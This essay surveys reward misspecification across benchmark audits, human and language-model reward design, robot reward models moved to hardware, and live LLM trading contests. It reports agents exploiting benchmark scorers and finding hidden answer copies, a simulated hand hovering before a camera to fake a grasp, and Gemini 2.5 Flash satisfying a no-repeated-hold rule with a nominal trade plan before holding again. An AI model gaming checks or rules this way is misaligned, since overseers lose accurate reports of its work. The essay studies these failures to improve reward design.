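These audits also count against a simple version of the frequency claim. A benchmark needs an automatic scorer and often has a stored answer, so it can offer shortcuts that ordinary work lacks. When an engineer asks an agent to fix a new bug, there is no official fix for the agent to copy. For this kind of error, distinguishing cases could well be more common in tests than in deployment.

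### Tests are easier to repair

Tests still have practical advantages over deployment. Researchers can keep a complete record of every run and repeat it cheaply. Roth and colleagues' 2,225 runs cost about $2,500, just over a dollar each. A hospital cannot repeat a month of deliveries under a different reward while keeping every patient and trolley in the same place.

Repairs can also work well. Thaman limited which files agents could read, protected the scoring program, checked each step and randomised intermediate results. Shortcuts fell from 6.5% of cases to 0.8%, while the success rate hardly changed (83.2% before, 82.8% after).

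Patching is not enough to fix some benchmarks. After one round of repairs, almost all of BenchJack's original exploits stopped working, but it found new ones, and the share of hackable tasks fell by more than half on only four of the ten benchmarks. Further rounds brought the share below 10% on those four, and to zero on two of them. Several of the other benchmarks had so little separation between the agent and the scorer that their designers would have to rebuild the benchmarks.

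Luo and colleagues found that rerunning a recorded exploit is not enough to confirm a repair. In one software task, their patch blocked the route an agent had used to reach the hidden material. When they let agents try the task afresh, an agent in one of seven attempts found another copy elsewhere in the system. They removed that copy and ran the task again. No agent reached the material, and one solved the problem honestly.

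## Studies of how designers write objectives

Outsiders could audit the benchmarks by reading the scoring programs. Reward functions are harder to check, so when Knox and colleagues reviewed those for autonomous driving, they wrote to many of the researchers who had designed them. In later studies, researchers gave practitioners a small task and watched them write a reward function for it.

### Eight checks on driving rewards

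Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, including every one they found at the leading robotics and machine-learning venues and some from respected venues that specialise in driving. They arbitrarily picked ten for closer study and applied eight checks to the reward functions in them. A reward function that fails any of the first five checks has a problem, while failing any of the last three is only a warning.

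| Check | Sign of trouble | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unsafe shaping | The reward encourages a way of driving instead of measuring outcomes | 13 of 19 papers clearly used shaping |
| Preference order | The reward ranks two trips in the opposite order from people | 7 of 9 rewards |
| Risk tolerance | The reward accepts more danger than people would | 9 of 9 rewards |
| Loopholes | A trained system keeps doing something unwanted that the reward encourages | One example, a racing car that stayed in the middle of the track |
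| Missing attributes | The reward ignores an outcome people care about | 10 of 10 rewards |
| Redundant attributes | Two terms measure the same outcome | No count |
| Trial and error | Designers adjust the reward until the agent does well | All 8 teams that described their process |
| Incomplete description | The paper omits part of the problem, such as when a run ends | 9 of 10 papers |

Some of these results depend on the researchers' judgment. Knox and colleagues decided which outcomes a driving reward should include, and they acknowledge that distinguishing shaping from a true objective is subjective. They were confident that 13 papers used shaping and called another two arguable.

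The shaped rewards encouraged habits such as keeping to the centre of the lane, steering straight and overtaking. These usually go with good driving, but each can be wrong in some situations. For example, one reward subtracts 0.25 points for changing lanes and 10 for a collision. Counting only those two terms, a car scores better by accepting a 2% risk of a crash than by changing lanes to avoid it, because the expected loss from the crash is 0.2 points and the lane change loses 0.25. Eight of the ten closely studied papers used shaping, and none of them separated the shaping from the true reward or offered a guarantee like that of potential-based shaping.

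### A crash or a parked car

For the second check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking space. Presumably almost everyone would prefer the parked car. The researchers could estimate scores for both cars under nine of the ten rewards, and under seven of them the car that crashed scored higher. One of the seven was for a racing video game, where this matters less.

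The reward published with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, shows how this happens. It gives 1 point per metre of progress and 0.05 points for each kilometre per hour of added speed. It takes away 2 points for swerving fully out of the lane and, by Knox and colleagues' account, at most 0.00002 points for damage. On a one-kilometre route, a car that reaches 60 km/h and crashes halfway earns

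500 + 3 − 2 − 0.00002 ≈ 501 points.

The parked car earns zero. Wrecking the car costs as much as falling 0.02 millimetres short of the destination.

An agent can still learn to drive reasonably well from this reward, because arriving safely earns 1,003 points. The flaw matters when a safe arrival is unlikely. Suppose fog is so thick that half of all trips end in a crash. People would want the car to stay parked, but setting out earns an average of 752 points. If the simulator has no fog, training will never include this case.

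The two rewards that ranked the parked car above the crash then faced the third check, which asks how many safe trips make up for one crash. If a reward scores a safe trip S, a parked car I and a crash C, driving and staying parked are equally good when the number of safe trips per crash is

(I − C) / (S − I).

One of the two rewards, for crossing a junction, gives 1 point for getting across and takes away 10 for a collision and 0.01 for each fifth of a second. Knox and colleagues estimated scores of 0.8 for crossing safely, −1 for waiting until time runs out and −10.1 for crashing. A safe crossing therefore scores 1.8 more than waiting and a crash scores 9.1 less, so driving scores better on average if the car makes more than about five safe crossings per crash (9.1/1.8). With crossings of about 20 metres, that means travelling more than 0.11 km per collision.

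The more cautious of the two had a threshold of 1.02 km. Even this would allow a car with a crash rate 2,000 times Knox and colleagues' rough estimate for drunk drivers aged 16 and 17. Requiring the car to be as safe as those drivers would mean raising the collision penalty in the junction reward from 10 points to about 180,000.

Designers have a reason to avoid large penalties for crashing. An agent that has barely learned to steer would crash constantly, discover that standing still scores better and stop learning. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it as the agent improves, or starting from a policy that can already drive.

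These reward functions came from research papers, most of which were presumably meant to demonstrate a learning method in a simulator. They do not show what companies use in cars on public roads. But the designers were specialists, and the errors were large enough to find with a few lines of arithmetic.

### Thirty experts and a small grid

Trial and error may explain why Knox and colleagues found no catastrophic loopholes in the published driving policies. A designer who saw a car driving in circles would change the reward. Knox and colleagues worried that a reward adjusted this way might work only in the setting where the designer tested it.

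In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 practitioners, 92% of whom had designed their latest reward by trial and error. They then gave 30 people with training in reinforcement learning an hour to train an agent on a task called Hungry Thirsty.

The agent moves around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It is hungry unless it ate on the previous step, and it can eat only when it is at the food and not thirsty. On each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. When it does, it has to return to the water to drink. Its true score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it is not hungry.

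Participants wrote the reward as four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. The simplest correct reward gives 1 point whenever the agent is fed, and every algorithm on offer could learn from it. Even so, 97% of participants added some kind of shaping. Here are two of the rewards that failed:

| Agent's condition | Simplest correct reward | First participant | Second participant |
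| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 | −1 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Fed, thirsty | 1 | 0.5 | −0.35 |
| Fed, not thirsty | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Under the first participant's numbers, an agent can collect 0.5 points per step by staying at the water and drinking, without ever eating. The numbers look sensible because being fed and not thirsty earns the most, but whether the agent would earn more by looking for food depends on how far away the food is.

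After drinking, the agent has ten steps on average before it becomes thirsty. If the food is three steps away, it spends about 2.7 of them walking and 7.3 eating, then walks back thirsty. If the food is nine steps away, it spends about 6.1 steps walking and only 3.9 eating, because it often becomes thirsty on the way and has to turn back. The average reward per step is roughly:

| Plan | Food 3 steps away | Food 9 steps away |
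| --- | --- | --- |
| Fetch food, eat until thirsty, return to drink | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| Stay at the water and drink | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Under this reward, an agent following the best policy therefore eats in the first layout and starves in the second, although the rules are the same in both.

Booth and colleagues ran a similar test on every submission, computing a near-optimal policy for each reward and checking whether it kept the agent fed as well as the policy for the correct reward did. Of the 30 rewards, 25 passed when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 passed when they were in opposite corners, so 53% of participants had written a reward that failed to encode the task. This is a clear case of misspecification because the agent fails even when it pursues the reward almost perfectly.

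The drop from 25 to 14 is good evidence that a change of environment can expose errors in a reward. It supports the frequency claim only if designers tend to test in easier layouts than the ones they deploy in. In the study, the software chose new corners each time a participant trained an agent, and one arrangement in three puts food and water in opposite corners. A participant who trained only the minimum of three agents had a 30% chance of never seeing that arrangement. Participants who did see it may have blamed the algorithm for the poor result.

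The study had only 30 participants, all but one of them students. With a sample that small, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 70%. A company's engineers would have more than an hour to write an objective, but their task would also be much harder than feeding an agent on a grid.

### Rewards that suit one algorithm

Booth and colleagues also reported that 15 of 22 participants (68%) had overfitted their reward, meaning that it worked well only with certain algorithms or settings. These 22 had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easy layout. The researchers retrained agents on all the rewards these participants had tried, using three standard algorithms, and counted a final choice as overfitted if an earlier attempt beat it by at least 20,000 fed steps, out of a million, with any of the three. One participant discarded a reward that achieved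 138,092 fed steps with one of the algorithms and submitted a reward that achieved 1,031.

This standard is fairly easy to meet, because participants tried about four rewards each, so a final choice typically faced about nine comparisons and had to lose only one. A separate experiment without human participants gives stronger support. Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 rewards by how well agents performed while learning from them, then ranked them again after changing one setting, the discount factor, from 0.99 to 0.8. The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation.

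This kind of overfitting may be a failure of learning rather than misspecification, but it can still surprise a company that changes its training algorithm and keeps the old reward.

### Judging one step at a time

Booth and colleagues asked participants to think aloud, and their comments help explain the invalid rewards. Most participants (83%) ranked the four conditions from best to worst and assigned numbers to match. The second participant in the table ranked "not thirsty" above "not hungry", which produced a reward that is maximized by drinking forever.

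But the algorithm maximises the total reward over a whole run, so a small reward on every step can outweigh a large one that is hard to reach. Only 30% of participants mentioned this. One of them, the first participant in the table, warned that rewarding a hungry agent for not being thirsty would keep it at the water. Knowing about the problem did not stop that participant from submitting a reward with the same flaw.

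Practitioners also have trouble recognising a bad reward. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) showed pairs of rewards for Hungry Thirsty, mostly drawn from Booth's study, to 11 practitioners, along with videos of 12 runs that an expert had supposedly ranked. Participants chose the reward that trained the better agent 65% of the time, and 55% of participants did no better than chance. When they also saw a score for how closely each reward matched the expert's ranking, they chose correctly at least 93% of the time.

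The expert's ranking came from the task's true score, which designers of real systems usually lack. The matching score can also hide a serious error. In Muslimani and colleagues' example, a driving reward gives 10 points for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A car that crashes on one trip in ten earns 4 points on average, so the reward ranks it above a parked car. The reward agrees with people on five of the six possible comparisons and scores 0.67 out of 1. The matching score gives every comparison equal weight, even though the one disagreement would put a dangerous car on the road.

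Knox is a co-author of all three of these studies of human designers, so they are less independent than three separate groups would be.

### Rewards written by language models

Designers can now ask a language model to write the reward. In Wang and colleagues' grid-world experiments, the model made mostly two kinds of mistakes. Some of its rewards, like the one that led an agent to walk in circles, rewarded individual steps too heavily, the same mistake people made in Hungry Thirsty. It also made errors about the software, such as confusing the numbers that stand for different actions.

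Better prompts and newer models helped. These are average success rates on two tasks that involve finding a key:

| Who wrote the bonuses | Key and door | Key and corridor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, basic prompt | 58.3% | 31.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, detailed prompt | 79.2% | 52.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, detailed prompt | 99.5% | 62.7% |
| Claude Opus 5, detailed prompt | 91.1% | 84.2% |
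| People | 100% | 29.2% |

The misreadings of the software disappeared with the detailed prompt, which described the software fully and warned about common mistakes. Results still varied a lot from one attempt to the next. When Wang and colleagues trained agents on five of Haiku's rewards for the first task, with five training runs each, 96% of the variation came from differences between the rewards. Retraining on a bad reward would therefore have helped little.

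They also let the models revise their rewards after short training runs. Opus 5 then reached 99.9% on both tasks, but none of the gains from revision in this comparison was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Revision could also make a reward worse. An automatic check flagged possible reward hacking whenever an agent earned a high reward but rarely succeeded. On running tasks with no definition of success, it did so every time, and the model responded by removing useful parts of the reward.

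Here a model does the trial and error instead of the designer. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) describes a similar loop for a racing game. A language model writes many rewards, a second model compares the trained agents on video, and a person comments on the best one. Automation makes it easier to try more rewards, but the final choice still depends on how the agents behave in the tested environment.

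Evidence from simulated driving is mixed. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) compares two sets of model-written rewards with four written by experts. In training, cars with the model-written rewards had a collision in 77% and 93% of runs, compared with 8% to 82% for cars with the experts' rewards. The paper concludes that model-written rewards cannot reliably encode safe driving. But the cars with those rewards drove further in each run, and they had fewer collisions per kilometre (1.18 and 0.81) than any of the cars with expert-written rewards (1.66 to 131). The car with the fewest collisions per run covered only 14 metres on average. On ten new routes, the success rate was 40% with both sets of model-written rewards and ranged from 0% to 50% with the experts' rewards. The systems also used different learning algorithms, so the rewards may not explain all the differences.

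Models may have more difficulty when a task involves trade-offs. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) asked Gemini 3 to write rewards for pandemic restrictions, insulin dosing and highway driving, tasks much like those Pan and colleagues had used. They compared how each reward and a known true reward ranked 500 runs. Even when Gemini 3 was given an extremely detailed description of the true reward, its rewards often matched the true ranking no better than those it wrote without any description.

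They got closer matches by asking for comparisons instead of a finished formula. Language models first propose a few things to measure, such as the number of critically ill patients and the strictness of a lockdown. A person or a model then chooses between imagined outcomes, for instance fewer patients under a long lockdown or more patients under a short one, and the method calculates weights from the answers. In the experiments, the answers came from the true reward or a language model, so the method has not yet been tested with human judges, whose answers can be inconsistent.

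Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, propose a similar procedure that chooses each question to rule out about half of the remaining possible weights. Both methods depend on measuring the right things. One of Shi and Knox's examples uses a car's peak acceleration or jerk to represent the goal of avoiding collisions. An emergency stop that saves a pedestrian would score worse on this measure than a gentle bump that knocks one over. Comparing imagined trips would not expose the error if the comparisons listed only acceleration, journey time and cost.

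## Trials that move robots from simulation to hardware

Most of these designers were writing rewards for simulators. A simulator stores the exact position and speed of everything in it, so a reward function can look them up. A physical robot has to estimate them from cameras and joint sensors, and any error in the estimate becomes an error in the proxy objective. Its motors and surroundings also behave differently from the simulated ones, so a different behaviour can score best.

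### What a robot has to estimate

Some goals are hard to measure even when a robot has good sensors. *Physical AI* (2026) notes that a program can compute an object's distance from its target given both positions, but measuring cleanliness requires other evidence.

In *SOLE-R1*, Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) trained a model to judge a robot's progress from video. For simulated videos, they calculated progress from the gripper's distance to the object and the object's distance to its destination. They didn't have these distances for real videos, so they assumed that successful demonstrations progress at a constant rate and labelled frame t of T with a progress of (t − 1)/(T − 1). If a gripper reaches a cup at frame 81 of a 101-frame video, that frame is labelled as 80% progress, although the cup has not moved yet.

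Engineers who train robots on hardware usually write a reward by hand and tune it by trial and error, or have people label each attempt. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) describes both methods as labour-intensive. Researchers are therefore training vision-language models, which take in images and text, to watch a robot and score its attempts.

Differences in physics matter even if the reward is measured perfectly. Suppose the office robot loses a point per second, and braking hard saves it two seconds a trip. Hard braking causes no damage in simulation, so the robot learns to do it. On the real robot, hard braking breaks a wheel once in 1,000 trips and the repair takes two hours, an average loss of 7.2 seconds per trip. Braking gently is now better under the same reward. A tight turn that works in simulation may also clip a door if the camera's signal arrives late, or fail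 on a wet floor or a loose cable that the simulator didn't include.

### Two early cases

In the block-stacking task described earlier, a simulated arm flipped a red block over instead of placing it on a blue one. Krakovna and colleagues explain that the reward needed at least two more conditions. The red block's top face had to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face had to line up with the top of the blue block.

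In another experiment, people watched a simulated hand on video and judged whether it had grasped a ball. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball, which looked like a grasp. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) attributes this to the single camera angle. More feedback from the same angle would have continued to reward this behavior.

Both are clear cases of misspecification, because a system that perfectly pursued block height or the viewers' approval could behave the same way. They were also easy to detect. A few seconds of video show that the block is upside down, and adding a second camera to a simulator takes little effort. Neither mistake damaged any equipment, and the researchers could change the reward and start again.

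### A robot dog that ran only in simulation

In *DrEureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024) tested how well rewards written for simulation carry over to real robots. They asked GPT-4 to write reward functions for a four-legged robot that had to run at 2 metres per second. They trained the robot in simulation on each reward, reported the results to GPT-4 and let it revise its code. Then they tested the trained robot on a five-metre track.

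In one version, GPT-4 received only the task. In the other, it also received a safety instruction, which asked for a level torso about 34 centimetres high and smooth leg movements within the joints' limits. With the physics of the simulator held fixed, the average speeds were:

| Instructions to GPT-4 | Speed in simulation | Speed on the robot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Task only | 1.83 m/s | 0 m/s |
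| Task and safety | 1.70 m/s | 1.21 m/s |

Without the safety instruction, the simulated robot ran on three feet with its hip dragging along the ground, and the real robot fell on its face at the starting line.

The two reward formulas show why. The task-only reward included the term e^(−(v − 2)²/2), where v is the robot's speed, and subtracted small amounts for jerky actions and for rotation, but it had no term for height. The other reward multiplied scores for speed, height, orientation, joint limits and smoothness. Its speed score was e^(−|v − 2|) and its height score was e^(−5|h − 0.34|), where h is the torso's height in metres.

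The task-only reward gives 0.99 to a robot that runs at 1.83 m/s with its torso 10 centimetres too low, and 0.96 to an otherwise equal robot that runs at 1.70 m/s with its torso at the right height. Both scores are before deductions, which are the same for the two robots. The safety version of the reward gives them 0.51 and 0.74 before the other factors, so the robot at the right height scores higher.

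This is close to the four-way comparison that most simulation experiments lack. Leaving out the safety instruction raised speed by 0.13 m/s in simulation but lowered it by 1.21 m/s on the robot. A team that chose the reward with the higher simulated speed would have picked the one that failed. Ma and colleagues expected this, because a robot can often score higher in simulation by overexerting its motors or moving unnaturally. However, the comparison covers only one final reward from each set of instructions, and speed is an incomplete measure of success, since the dragging hip was already a bad sign in simulation.

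Whether the objective was at fault is also debatable. A robot that pursued the task-only reward perfectly on the real track would not have fallen, since falling earns very little. On this view, the fall was a failure of learning, caused by training in an inaccurate simulator. But Krakovna and colleagues count the choice of training environment as part of the task specification, and by that standard the designers specified the wrong task. The distinction matters little for the repair, because either a better reward or a better simulator might have prevented the fall.

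### What randomised physics changed

Ma and colleagues also varied physical properties such as friction, the robot's mass and the strength of its motors between simulation runs, so that the trained robots would cope with conditions a little different from any one simulation. To find sensible limits, they changed one property at a time and recorded the range in which an already trained robot still performed well. GPT-4 then picked narrower ranges within those limits. For friction, the limits were 0 to 10, and in one case GPT-4 chose 0.5 to 5.

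All the robots in this table trained on the reward with the safety instruction:

| Physics during training | Speed on the robot | Distance, out of 5 m |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed | 1.21 m/s | 4.17 m |
| Ranges chosen by human engineers | 1.35 m/s | 4.83 m |
| Full ranges in which the first robot coped | 1.43 m/s | 4.33 m |
| Ranges GPT-4 chose within those limits | 1.66 m/s | 4.64 m |
| Ranges GPT-4 chose without any limits | 0.09 m/s | 0.31 m |

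In the last row, 15 of the 16 trained policies moved so dangerously that the researchers scored them as zero. Many immediately tripped the motors' power protection. These policies were trained with the same reward as the successful ones, so a policy can fail completely on hardware without any change in the objective.

The robot reached 1.83 m/s when trained with the best of GPT-4's 16 sets of physics ranges, compared with 1.32 m/s when people designed both the reward and the ranges. It also performed as well or better with GPT-4's ranges than with the human design on artificial grass, on a pavement and with socks on its feet.

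In a second task, turning a cube in a robotic hand, the simulator sometimes reported extremely fast spinning. A reward could have led a policy to exploit this flaw, so the researchers asked for only 0.25 radians per second. The best policy turned the real cube about one and a half times in 20 seconds, compared with half a turn for the human-designed policy. On average, though, the new policies dropped the cube after 16 seconds, while the human-designed one held it for the full 20.

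A robot can perform better on hardware than in simulation. In a third task, the four-legged robot had to balance on a yoga ball, which the simulator treated as rigid even though a real one is soft and bouncy. The robot stayed on for an average of 10.7 seconds in simulation and 15.4 seconds in the laboratory. One reason is that the simulated robot faced a wide range of disturbances and physical conditions. In the laboratory, a person also held the robot on a horizontal leash to catch it if it fell.

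### Reward models that watch the robot

DrEureka used its rewards in simulation, where the program could look up the robot's height and speed. A robot that keeps learning on hardware also needs something to judge its attempts there.

Lee and colleagues compared three judges for a real arm that had to move a toy monkey onto a towel and open a drawer. A person marked each attempt as a success or failure, while the two models gave it a score from 1 to 5. One model was the researchers' own RoboReward and the other was Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5. After training on each judge's rewards, the arm's success rates over 20 trials were:

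| Source of the reward | Toy monkey | Drawer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

The gap between the person and RoboReward (15 successes against 10 on the first task) could be partly luck, since there were only 20 trials. Still, the results suggest that the choice of judge matters a lot.

A judge's accuracy can also vary between laboratories. On real robot videos from different sources, Gemini 3 Pro's scores were off by an average of 0.37 points on one set and 1.49 on another. The proxy objective can therefore get worse when a robot moves to a new place, even if the robot's skills carry over.

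In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) then tested a smaller version of RoboReward against their own reward model, also called Robometer, on another arm. The arm had to take a bowl out of a dish rack and put it on a cluttered table. Each attempt ended when the reward model in use reported success. During training, RoboReward reported success 51 times, and 45 of those reports (88%) were false. Robometer reported success 18 times, always correctly. The paper does not give the number of failures that each model correctly recognised, so false-positive rates cannot be calculated.

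Many of the false reports of success came when the arm moved the wrong object. The arm lost up to a point at every step until the model reported success, so the reward may favour a wrong object that is quicker to fetch. For example, if the arm can fetch a nearby cup in 60 steps and the target bowl in 100, and the model reports success for either, the arm loses at most 60 points with the cup and at most 100 with the bowl.

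The arm's success rate still rose from 20% to 55% with RoboReward, compared with 85% with Robometer. RoboReward did worse on a longer task, in which the arm had to put a toy corn cob into a pot and then put the lid on. It often gave the highest score when the corn landed near the pot, and the trained arm often dropped the corn elsewhere in the dish rack. The arm's success rate on this task stayed at 20% with RoboReward but rose to 70% with Robometer.

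The arm had tended to drop the corn near the pot even before this training, so the false reports reinforced an existing mistake. Schroeder and colleagues describe more inventive exploitation by robots that learned from scratch, starting with random movements. These robots quickly found behaviours that general-purpose models such as GPT-5 wrongly classified as successful, though most of the trials took place in simulation. A robot that starts with some skill may explore fewer strange behaviours and so have fewer chances to find such exploits.

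### The wrong drawer

Despite its clean record elsewhere, Robometer made errors on another task. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) used it to train a simulated arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already slightly open. Robometer often gave high scores for opening the upper drawer further. In one set of simulated runs, its success detector accepted 89% of the attempts that opened the wrong drawer but only 73% of those that opened the right one.

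The researchers then tested the trained policies on a real arm and cabinet, with 120 trials for each condition. As a control, they trained other policies on the simulator's exact measurement of how far the middle drawer had opened:

| Training reward | Opened the middle drawer | Opened the upper drawer instead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before this training | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
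| Exact measurement | 20.0% | 10.0% |

Only the reward differed, so it caused the increase in wrong-drawer failures. The usual checks would have missed this because the success rate rose and, in simulation, a random success outscored a random failure 85% of the time. But in most of those failures the arm achieved very little. Against wrong-drawer failures alone, a success scored higher only 54% of the time, barely better than chance.

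Luo and colleagues explain the increase with a formula for training that keeps a policy close to its starting point. The new share of each outcome is proportional to

old share × e^(kr),

where r is its score and k measures how strongly the training optimises. If we treat every attempt with the same outcome as having the same score, and set k to 2, their simulation gives roughly:

| Outcome | Share before | Average score | Predicted share after |
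| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opens the middle drawer | 17% | 0.64 | 29% |
| Opens the upper drawer instead | 14% | 0.61 | 23% |
| Other failure | 69% | 0.18 | 48% |

Opening the right drawer and opening the wrong one both become more common because both score above the overall average of 0.32, so the wrong drawer does not have to outscore the right one. The measured shares after training were close to these, at 27% and 25%.

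Stronger optimisation can produce worse results. In another simulated setup, training concentrated on the highest-scoring behaviours. In one run, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8 to 54 out of 64 attempts, while successes fell from 12 to 4.

A small change in the scene could determine whether the flaw did harm. In a simulated stacking task, the arm had to put a bright red cube on a block and ignore a similar cube beside it. With the cubes in one arrangement, training on Robometer raised wrong stacks from 20% to 69%. When the researchers swapped the cubes and trained again, wrong stacks fell from 18% to zero. Testing only the second arrangement would have made the reward seem safe.

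In the drawer task, Robometer produced 9.2 percentage points more wrong-drawer failures than the exact reward in simulation, and 14.2 points more on the real arm. The hardware figure has a 95% interval of about 4 to 25 points, so this is good evidence that the flaw persisted on hardware but weak evidence that the move made it worse. The researchers had matched the real cabinet and cameras closely to the simulated ones, so the shift was probably smaller than a product would face in people's kitchens.

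### Bad goals and missing skills

The arm in Liang and colleagues' trials used π0, a general-purpose policy pretrained on many tasks to follow written instructions. Before any further training, the arm succeeded in 20% of attempts in the cluttered scene. It sometimes hit the dish rack, missed the pot or moved the wrong object.

The instruction was to put the bowl on the table. A robot that perceived the scene perfectly and followed this instruction would not have hit the rack, so the collisions were capability failures, as were the attempts in which the corn missed the pot. Moving the wrong object is harder to classify. The policy may have failed to recognise the bowl, or it may have learned to pick up whatever was easiest to reach, which would be goal misgeneralisation. Changing the instruction but not the scene would help distinguish these explanations, because a robot that ignores the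 named object will keep picking up the same thing.

Luo and colleagues tried this on the reward model, Robometer. When they changed the instruction to name the upper drawer, it still gave higher scores to attempts that opened the middle one. It identified the task as opening a drawer but did not reliably distinguish which drawer the instruction meant. As with the flawed benchmarks, this capability failure gave any robot trained on the model's scores a misspecified objective.

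Lee and colleagues' results suggest that much of a robot's initial trouble with unfamiliar tasks comes from a lack of skill. Both tasks were new to their robot arm, which succeeded only 5% and 10% of the time. Training on a person's judgments raised these rates to 75% and 90%, so practice with an adequate reward removed most of the failures.

### A robot in the house

In *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, Dragan (2024) describes a hypothetical household example that she used to worry about. A robot told to clean up a room finds a carefully built house of cards, and may clear it away because nobody told it that the cards mattered. Dragan now thinks that a modern language model would know to leave the cards alone, but she still worries that developers have no reliable way to make this knowledge part of what the robot optimises.

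With robot vacuums, too, the same accident can result from a misspecified objective or a capability failure. Suppose a vacuum earns a point for every square metre it covers and drives through dog faeces on the carpet. The objective is misspecified, because smeared carpet counts as covered and the vacuum would do this even with perfect perception. If its makers had included a penalty for touching pet waste but the vision system misclassified the waste as a shadow, the accident would be a capability failure.

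The makers would probably need to fix both the objective and the camera, as with the vase missing from the office robot's list. They might also be slow to learn of the problem, because the vacuum's log would show a completed clean and the owner might not see the carpet until the evening.

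## Live trials of language-model agents that handle money

Language-model agents, like the household robot in Dragan's example, usually get their objective as a sentence. Since 2025, companies have given such agents real money and told them to make a profit. That instruction doesn't state most of the owner's limits, including how much risk is acceptable and how to treat strangers.

An agent that perfectly follows an instruction to "maximise profit" can ruin its owner. Suppose it has $10,000 and can place ten successive bets, each with a 55% chance of doubling the stake and a 45% chance of losing it. Expected profit is highest if the agent bets everything every time, which gives an average final balance of about $25,900. That average comes entirely from a 0.25% chance of winning all ten bets and ending up with $10.24 million. In the other 99.75% of cases, the agent loses everything. Betting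 a tenth of the balance each time gives an average of only $11,050 but never leaves less than about $3,490. Most owners would prefer this cautious strategy, even though its expected profit is lower.

### Six models with $10,000 each

The startup Nof1 ran a trading contest called Alpha Arena in October and November 2025. According to Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, each of six language models received $10,000 to trade on a cryptocurrency exchange without human help. The models could bet on whether six cryptocurrencies would rise or fall, and could use leverage to take positions larger than the money behind them. Every two or three minutes, each model received price data and its account status, but no news. The goal was to maximise profit, but Nof1 also showed each model its Sharpe ratio, a measure of return per unit of risk, to discourage reckless bets.

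Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026), a Chinese-language review of the contest, gives the returns after 17 days:

| Model | Return |
| --- | --- |
| Qwen3-Max | +22.32% |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | +4.89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −30.81% |
| Grok 4 | −45.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −56.71% |
| GPT-5 | −62.66% |

The average result was a loss of 28%. Some of this may have been bad luck, but the errors Nof1 describes are mostly capability failures. In early test runs, the agents traded so often that fees wiped out their small gains. Fees reduce profit, so trading this often failed both the written objective and the owner's. Several models also read the price data backwards when the newest price came first, even though the prompt explained the order.

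One of Nof1's tests before the contest exposed a badly written rule. Nof1 temporarily barred Gemini 2.5 Flash from choosing "hold" more than three times in a row, presumably to make it reconsider its positions. The model's private reasoning included an objection that it could not hold a fourth time. The model then issued a trading-plan command with a neutral justification and went back to holding. The rule counted only consecutive holds, so a model could satisfy it without reconsidering anything.

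### Later trading contests

In a second run that began in November 2025, eight models traded tokens that tracked US technology stocks. They competed in four contests: one with baseline instructions, one with strict limits on losses, one in which each model could see its rivals' results, and one that allowed maximum leverage. Each model had $10,000 per contest, for a total of $320,000. ThinkAdvisor (2026) reports that the models lost about a third of this money and that only six of the 32 results were profitable.

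In the contest where models could see their rivals' results, Grok 4.20 made 158 trades and Qwen made 1,418 under the same prompt. If each trade cost $2, Qwen would have spent more than a quarter of its $10,000 on fees. Qwen had made only 43 trades in the whole first contest, but the market and the instructions had both changed since then, so it is hard to say which caused the difference.

The University of Hong Kong reports milder results from six weeks of live trading with newer models. Qwen gained nearly 10%, GLM and GPT roughly broke even, and DeepSeek lost 15.10%. The researchers did not prescribe a strategy, and three of the models each made more than 1,000 trades.

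ThinkAdvisor also cites a comparison of 11 such arenas by the blog Flat Circle. Every arena had at least one profitable model, but the median model made money in only two. A profitable winner means little when many models compete. In Alpha Arena's second run, models made a profit 19% of the time. If eight models each had that chance and their results were independent, at least one would make a profit 81% of the time.

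### Backtests and memorised prices

Traders normally test a strategy by running it on historical prices, which they call a backtest. When a language model does the trading, its decisions may draw on news and prices from after the simulated date, because its training data includes them. Finance researchers call this lookahead bias. For example, if researchers in 2026 ask a model to trade as if it were March 2020, its training data already includes accounts of that year's crash.

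A model with no trading skill can look profitable on past data if it has memorized some of the price moves. Suppose it has memorized whether prices rose or fell on one day in five and guesses on the rest. It is right on all of the memorized days and half of the others, or 60% of days. If it gains 1% of a fixed stake when right and loses 1% when wrong, it makes 0.2% per day on average, or 50% over 250 trading days. In a live market it has no memorized outcomes to use, so its average return is zero before fees.

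A backtest has the same flaw as a benchmark whose answers an agent can find, because the model may have seen the test prices in training. Researchers could use only prices from after the model's training ended, but for a new model that leaves a few months of data at most. Sina adds that a model can make different decisions from the same prompt, so a backtest may be hard to reproduce.

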